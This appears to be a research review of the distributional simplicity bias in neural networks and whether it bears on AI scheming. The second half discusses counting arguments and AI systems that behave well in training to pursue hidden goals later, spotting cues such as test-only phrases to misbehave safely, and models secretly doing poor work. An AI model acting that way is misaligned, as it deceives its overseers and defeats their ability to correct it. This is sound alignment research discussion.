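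The larger models moved further away from low-order n-grams than the smaller ones did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the suggestion that large models are better at retaining n-gram features, because the two studies used different text. A large model can use more complex cues in a normal sentence and still adapt to a page of jumbled words.

Other work has found low-order statistics inside the network. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to about a billion weights for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current one alone. They froze each model and trained a mask that sets most of its weights to zero, rewarding the mask for matching bigram probabilities and penalizing it for each weight kept. The match stopped improving once the mask kept about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. In the billion-weight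 Pythia model, a mask that kept only 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings produced losses that correlated at 0.959 with those of a true bigram model. The best correlation for any mask was 0.987, compared with 0.632 for the complete model.

Training a mask could itself create bigram predictions that the model never made. Chang and Bergen found such subnetworks even in untrained models, though with lower correlations. Their removal experiment is more convincing. Removing the bigram subnetwork made a trained model repeat a single common token, while removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, spread over the same parts of the network, had almost no effect.

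The subnetworks matched bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the complete model was closest to them. For subnetworks with 500,000 weights, the correlation was 0.949 at that point and 0.919 at the end of training. A model therefore keeps improving its learned bigram statistics after its overall predictions have come to depend on longer contexts, and later learning adds to these statistics without erasing them.

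### Tokens that are not adjacent

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) covered part of what the Pythia experiments left out. The team built clones of text collections that contain only interactions among a limited number of tokens, which can be anywhere in the passage. To make a clone, they trained a simplified transformer whose attention weights depend only on positions, with a squaring operation between its layers. Each squaring lets the model combine more tokens, so a model with n layers can represent interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 of them. The limit is 3 tokens with two layers, 9 with four and 33 with six. They then rewrote real passages by repeatedly masking a token and sampling a replacement from the simplified model.

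The main test used a standard four-layer transformer that learned to fill in masked words in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Up to about 6,000 steps, its loss was the same on all the clones. On the 3-token clone, the loss barely changed after 10,000 steps. On the 9-token clone, it fell until about 30,000 steps, and on the 33-token clone, it was still falling when training ended at around 100,000. The losses levelled off in the same order for a model trained on Wikipedia articles and for a two-layer model that predicted the next token, as Pythia does, although the two-layer model's loss on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps.

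The loss on the low-order clones levelled off but did not rise, as with the 3-gram text in the Pythia study. Since the limits jump from 3 to 9 to 33, the clones can't show whether a model learns three-token interactions before four-token ones. Rende and colleagues tested this order on artificial sequences of 20 tokens that contained only four-token interactions. The loss of a three-layer version of their simplified model plateaued first at the level of the best two-token approximation, then at that of the best three-token approximation, before the model learned the full pattern. They also acknowledge that the clones may keep some of the original text's structure, because the rewriting starts from real passages.

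*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation for plateaus like these. It studies transformers that must work out the n-gram statistics of a sequence while reading it, and shows that the solutions for shorter n-grams are near-stationary points, where the slope of the loss is almost zero. Training slows down near these points, as it does near the saddles in the theory of Zhang and colleagues. The result concerns simplified data, but there the simpler solutions do correspond to lower-order statistics.

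### From statistics to skills

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn simple skills first, which the evidence that they learn short n-grams first doesn't establish. It recorded when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, first reached a fixed accuracy on each of 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural, or translating a word and then capitalizing it. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs and a range from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and multi-step tasks generally came late. A combined task emerged no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, and before at least one of them in the other 22.

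This is evidence for a stable order of learning, but only weak evidence for the DSB. The agreement between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues measured accuracy relative to each model's own best score. Their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, whereas Pythia's trough and rise on unigram and bigram text end after about two billion. More importantly, nobody has established which order of statistics each skill requires. Even copying, which seems simple, depends on a match between distant tokens, which could be any tokens. Liu and colleagues warn that researchers often leave "simplicity" underspecified, and that measures of a function's complexity cannot measure a task's complexity.

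### Low order or high frequency?

The objection from Biderman and colleagues, that networks may simply prefer frequent patterns, applies to all of these results as well as to the image tests. If it is correct, the order of a statistic has no influence of its own.

The objection is especially strong for text, because an n-gram can never be more common than the shorter n-grams inside it. Every occurrence of "one of the", for example, contains an occurrence of "of the". A model that learned n-grams strictly in order of frequency would therefore tend to learn unigrams before bigrams and bigrams before trigrams, which is the order Michaelov and colleagues observed.

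Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, varied how often countries appeared in the training data. They trained models with 163 million weights on ordinary text plus a small share of artificial sentences comparing, for example, the areas of two countries. Early in training, a model asked whether France or Brazil is larger tends to answer France, which appears about three times as often in the training data. This bias peaked at step 200 and was gone by step 1,000. The models then favoured whichever country came first or last in the question, and finally learned to answer correctly. When Chan and colleagues selected the ordinary text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early bias was much weaker. It almost vanished when they did the same to the artificial sentences.

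Frequency thus causes the early habit, but both interpretations predict this, because how often a country's name appears is a unigram statistic. Making the names equally common removes both the difference in frequency and the low-order information.

An experiment has to vary order and frequency independently to separate their effects. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) came close by training networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. Both were present in every example, and no group of three or fewer of the four inputs gives any information about whether their sum is odd. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later. This suggests that order matters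 even when frequency is equal. But frequency could still explain the result, because each value of a single input occurs in half the examples, while each combination of four inputs occurs in only one sixteenth.

Artificial text could settle the matter by making a high-order pattern more common than a low-order one. For example, G could always follow E and H always follow F, with E and F equally common. A model can learn this rule from bigrams alone. Elsewhere in the text, two tokens are each A or B at random, and the next token is C if they match and D if they differ. Either of the first two tokens alone gives no information about whether C or D comes next, so learning this rule requires trigrams. Each rule determines which of two equally likely tokens comes next, so learning it lowers the model's loss by one bit whenever the rule applies.

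If the three-token rule applies once in 100 tokens and the bigram rule once in 10,000, the strict form of the DSB predicts that the model will learn the bigram rule first, and the frequency account predicts the opposite. Researchers could then make every individual combination equally common in a second run. The three-token rule would have to apply twice as often as the bigram rule, because it has four combinations and the bigram rule has two. If the model still learned the bigram rule first, order would matter independently of frequency. The kernel-regression results of Karkada and colleagues suggest that both order and frequency will matter, since in their formula a strong enough signal can outweigh the advantage of low order. Researchers could also vary the two frequencies to measure how much more common a three-token pattern must be before a model learns it first.

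## Whether the result supports optimism about AI alignment

In the paper, Belrose and colleagues make no claim about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. In the impact statement, they hope only that a better understanding of generalization will help people build "more robust and predictable machine learning models". Belrose and Pope made the claim about alignment in an essay published about three weeks after the preprint, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). The essay concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

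The essay never names the DSB. It relies on two other biases and leaves a fuller discussion of inductive bias to a future post. According to the notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *Nora Belrose* (2024), the progression of networks from simple to complex patterns "could have important implications for AI safety", but the notes don't specify which. Anyone who wants to use the paper as evidence against scheming therefore has to supply most of the argument.

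### The counting argument and its parody

Belrose and Pope mainly target the counting argument, which they take from *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. If an AI system makes long-term plans and understands that it is in training, almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to behave well for now. But a system that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. In that sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more compelling, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer only justify giving the possibility substantial weight.

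Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but an overfitted network can do almost anything on that data. So there are "more" overfitted networks, and training should produce one of them.

Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers, so a function picked at random from those that fit the training examples would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right. Roughly one such function in 10^185,000,000 would get more than half of the new problems right. Trained networks generalize to new problems anyway. The counting argument also wrongly predicts that wider networks, which can represent more functions, should generalize worse than narrow ones.

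Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the loss that rewards a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. In one experiment, the poisoned networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored under 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50% and ordinary training gave 98.5%. The bad solutions were also close to the ordinary one in weight space.

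This shows that bad solutions exist, but not how much of weight space they occupy, because Goldstein's team had to change the loss to find them. If good solutions occupy far more space, even a random search among the weights that fit the training data would usually find a good one. The parody would then refute arguments that count functions, but not arguments that count weight settings.

### What the order of learning adds

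The DSB could help explain good generalization, because low-order statistics are easier to estimate from limited data. If two CIFAR-10 classes had identical statistics and the sampling errors were roughly Gaussian, chance would produce a gap of more than five standard errors about once in 1.7 million comparisons. We should then expect no such gaps among the 3,072 means, but almost 2,800 among the 4.8 billion third-order moments. A network that learns means first therefore starts with patterns that are likely to hold for new pictures.

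The distributional simplicity bias (DSB) explains why a network generalizes early in training, but not why it still does at the end, since by then the image classifiers had lost much of their sensitivity to low-order statistics. A poisoned network and an ordinary one fit the same training images but get opposite test results, and both may well use means before covariances. Nobody has shown that this order of learning determines which of the two solutions training reaches.

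Other explanations based on simplicity have a similar weakness. Classical learning theory proves that a learner restricted to a simple class of models will generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey, points out that newer explanations define simplicity for individual models rather than for classes of models, and have no comparable proof.

A preference for simple patterns can also make generalization worse. If every bird in the training set is in front of blue sky and every truck is on a grey road, average colour is enough to separate the classes, and a network that relies on it will misclassify a bird standing in the road. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reviews research on such shortcuts and ways to reduce them. One method, Group DRO, encourages a network to learn features that work across subgroups of the data. Another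 method, training several models and selecting one, has uncovered predictive patterns that ordinary training usually misses.

The simplicity bias can be so strong that a network uses only the simplest feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes this problem, along with a recent result that the bias is strong enough to make transformers fail on some specially constructed noisy data sets. Whether the bias helps depends on whether the simple pattern still holds in the new situation.

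### From generalization to alignment

Neither the paper nor the essay sets out an argument from the DSB to alignment. A reconstruction in its strongest form might have these premises:

1. Networks learn low-order statistics first, and learn more complex structure only when it lowers the loss further.
2. Training therefore ends with a network that is about as simple as the data allow.
3. Behaving as developers want is simpler, in the same sense, than scheming.
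4. Scheming lowers the training loss no further than good behaviour does, so training doesn't favour the added complexity.

If all of these were true, training would be unlikely to produce a schemer.

The experiments support the claim that networks learn low-order statistics first, at least for the lowest orders. They don't show that networks learn complex structure only when they need it. Even if that were true, modern training data require a lot of complex structure, and language models move beyond word-pair statistics in the first 1% of training. A network that is "about as simple as the data allow" may still be able to plan, model its own situation and predict what people will believe. Scheming would then require little extra complexity, because the network would already have most of the necessary abilities. In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes concedes that most possible networks can't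 deceive effectively, but argues that this doesn't matter for powerful AI, because anyone discussing such systems already assumes that training gave them that ability.

The behaviour that developers want may also not be the simplest pattern in the data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the system learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A reviewer of the essay takes this as a sign that generalization is less chaotic than naive counting arguments imply, since countless strange strategies would also have fitted the corrected data. That seems right, but the fix depended on someone noticing the failure. And if networks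 prefer frequent patterns, as Biderman and colleagues suggest they might, their behaviour will follow what is common in the data, whether or not developers want it.

A deeper problem with comparing good behaviour and scheming is that nobody knows how to express either one in moments. During training, a perfect schemer and an honest system receive the same inputs and produce the same outputs, so every statistic of those data is the same for both. The DSB concerns the order in which networks learn statistics of the data, so we can't use it to predict which system training will produce.

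We could instead compare the statistics that each system uses to choose its outputs. A schemer has to recognize when it can safely misbehave, and the cue might be a low-order statistic, such as a single token giving the year or a short phrase that appears only in tests. An honest system that follows an unusual instruction may have to relate dozens of distant words. The schemer needs that ability too, but the example shows that detecting an opportunity need not be the hard part. Research on inductive bias mostly concerns statistical properties such as frequencies and correlations, and provides no established way to draw conclusions about goals or plans from them.

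Belrose and Pope's own evidence has a similar gap. They argue that spectral bias, the preference for slowly varying functions, works against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. But spectral bias doesn't always prevent networks from learning such changes, since language models learn that adding "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer. A cue that is subtle in the raw text may also be prominent in the network's internal representation of it.

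They add that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would have difficulty carrying out the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. But a language model that writes out its reasoning can use each step as input for the next, so the number of layers doesn't limit the length of the chain.

Belrose and Pope might object to comparing goals at all. They reject the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" separate from the rest of its machinery, and regard goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour. They think the way to predict an AI's goals is to study the behaviour in its training data. This makes alignment a question about generalization, so inductive bias is relevant in principle. But they acknowledge that which of several conflicting patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations is still an open question, and it is the one that matters most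 for scheming.

They also argue that deep learning must be "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", because it would be economically useless otherwise. But products also become useful because developers who see a failure change the data or the training method until it disappears. Their usefulness is weaker evidence about scheming, because a successful schemer wouldn't reveal the failure during training.

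### Counting weighted by simplicity

Simplicity can also be a reason to expect scheming. If a schemer can have almost any goal, training can give it a very simple one, whereas a well-behaved system needs a more specific and therefore more complex goal. Carlsmith discusses this argument in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the same report, and treats it separately from the strict counting argument, although people sometimes present the two together. Carlsmith also complains that such discussions are often vague about what "simplicity" means.

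Belrose and Pope agree that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, it just means "likely" and can't show that schemers are likely. They offer a second parody, in which a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting because an overfitted network could do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer.

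This parody is weaker than the one about counting functions. A network that adds correctly on its 992 training problems and answers "0" to everything else must distinguish those problems from the other 100 million. If the training problems were chosen at random, specifying them takes about 18,000 bits on top of the rule for addition. Plain addition is much simpler, so a preference for short descriptions correctly predicts that the network will generalize.

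Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected counting argument in the discussion of the essay. Byrnes later explained that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin", because a simple specification leaves more bits free to take any value. If programs are 100 bits long, a function that needs only 20 bits leaves 80 free, so 2^80 programs compute it. Only 2^40 programs compute a function that needs 60 bits, so the simpler function has about a trillion times as many programs. This is why counting programs predicts generalization, even though counting functions predicts overfitting.

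Byrnes argues that this kind of count still favours misaligned goals. The specification "pick a goal at random when training starts" is shorter than a description of helpfulness, and a capable system with almost any goal could do well in training by scheming. Byrnes also acknowledges that deception takes extra computation, because the system must keep track of both the truth and its cover story. A preference for fast computation would therefore count against scheming, though perhaps only very slightly.

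The reviewer asks what counting hypotheses adds once they are weighted by simplicity. Counting lottery tickets works because every ticket has the same chance of winning, but if some hypotheses are much more probable than others, their number matters little. Belrose and Pope object to the choice of model. They trace much of the literature on scheming to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weights programs by their length, and argue that neural networks look nothing like it.

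The DSB doesn't settle this dispute, because the order of a pattern is different from the length of its description. The rule "answer yes if an odd number of these 20 switches are on" takes one line to describe, but if the switches are set at random, any 19 of them give no information about the answer, so the pattern is of very high order. As *Sometimes less is more* explains in its review of earlier theory, such rules are hard for SGD because they don't break down into lower-order correlations. A list of 3,072 arbitrary pixel means, on the other hand, is of the lowest order but needs a long description. Evidence that networks learn low-order statistics first is therefore not evidence that they prefer short programs, and it doesn't show whether a short specification of a goal would be easy to learn.

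The underlying disagreement is about the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. Belrose and Pope reject it because the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. The post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (May 2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are chosen at random on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random from anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, someone who counts possible AI goals has to choose a space of goals to count in, and that choice can determine the answer.

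Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post's author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train AI systems. One commenter replied that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space, unless someone built very specific information into it. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and argued by analogy that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

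Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, similarly compares these arguments to creation
calculations of the odds that a protein would assemble itself by chance. Evolution doesn't draw proteins at random, and developers don't draw minds at random either, because they build on earlier systems and use data that come mostly from people. Gyges concludes that disaster isn't inevitable, but accepts that careless developers could still cause one. These writers ask for measured facts about how training selects networks, and the DSB is one. But it mostly covers the start of training and the simplest statistics, while the dispute about goals concerns highly capable systems.

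### The 0.1% estimate

Belrose and Pope reach their estimate mainly by rejecting arguments for scheming. That removes reasons to expect scheming, but a probability as low as 0.1% also requires strong evidence against it. Someone who started at 5% would need evidence about 50 times more likely to appear if training doesn't produce schemers than if it does. The two inductive biases that Belrose and Pope mention "very briefly" are much weaker evidence than that, and the DSB adds little to them.

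Covert misbehaviour by AI models is more direct evidence about the estimate, but it is hard to interpret. A model that secretly does poor work is deceiving its users, though it is scheming only if it behaved well in training so that it could pursue another goal later. It might instead have learned a bad habit from flawed rewards, or be acting on ethical objections that it acquired in training. The estimate also covers only scheming that emerges spontaneously, so models that researchers train to deceive are not evidence against it. None of these cases would test the DSB, because a network can learn means before covariances and still become either honest or deceptive.
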